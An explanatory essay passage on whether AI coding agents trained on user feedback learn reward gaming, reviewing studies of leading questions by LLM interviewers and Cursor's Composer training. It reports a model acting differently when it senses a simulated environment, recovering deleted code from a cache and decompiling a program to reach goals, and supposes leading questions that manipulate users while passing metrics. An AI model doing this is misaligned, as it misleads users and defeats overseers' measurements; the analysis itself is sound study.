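No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have taught a language model to ask leading questions through training. Studies of AI interviewers measure only how often models ask them without such training, and the results are mixed.

The most worrying figures come from *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing* (Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4 Turbo interviewed simulated children about possible abuse, with instructions never to ask leading questions. It averaged 17.7 questions of types that experts advise against, compared with 6.8 for professionals who had practiced with feedback and 14.5 for those who had not. But besides leading questions, these types include repeated questions and ordinary yes-or-no questions, and the model drew out no more false details than the trained professionals.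 When it only had to suggest the next question for a written excerpt, 3.7% of its questions offered the child options or a yes-or-no choice, compared with 31.4% for psychologists.

In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) had either ChatGPT or an untrained adult question 78 children about a video. The two asked similar proportions of recommended questions and elicited similar amounts of false information per question. Anugraha and colleagues found very few leading questions in interviews that two AI systems held with 70 workers.

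These models gained nothing from an easy answer, so the studies can't show what a model would learn if it did. Leading questions are also harder to discover by trial and error than delaying ones, because a leading question is rewarded only after the user agrees, the model makes the edit and the user keeps it, while a delaying question avoids the penalty immediately.

### Whether real users expose the tricks

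Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live users makes a model more likely to try gaming the reward, but also makes this harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score, while real users have work to finish and are less forgiving. Each trick therefore reveals a flaw that developers can fix. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

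In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says that the model can sometimes tell when its environment is simulated and then tries tricks to get a better reward. Simulated users can also be more patient than real ones.

But the condition about the reward was not met. Composer's questions went to real users, and training still reinforced them. Cursor says it caught the problem through monitoring, and doesn't mention complaints. Meanwhile, users were working with the faulty versions. Monitoring also works in simulations. While training Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks, Cursor used its monitoring tools to catch the model recovering deleted code from a leftover cache file and decompiling a program to reconstruct part of it. The advantage of live training may therefore come less from users' unforgiving reactions than from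 the extra things a company can measure, such as how often people get the edits they asked for.

Feedback from live users also exposes delays much better than it exposes leading questions. When a model keeps asking questions instead of editing, the editing rate falls and users get annoyed. When it uses a leading question to talk them into adding a loading animation, the editing rate holds steady, the edit stays in the code and nobody sends a dissatisfied message. Leading questions could therefore improve every measure in Cursor's A/B test.

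Cursor expects future agents to work for hours between messages, so users will judge finished work more often than individual edits. That should make a cosmetic fix easier to notice, as long as someone checks how long the page takes to load.
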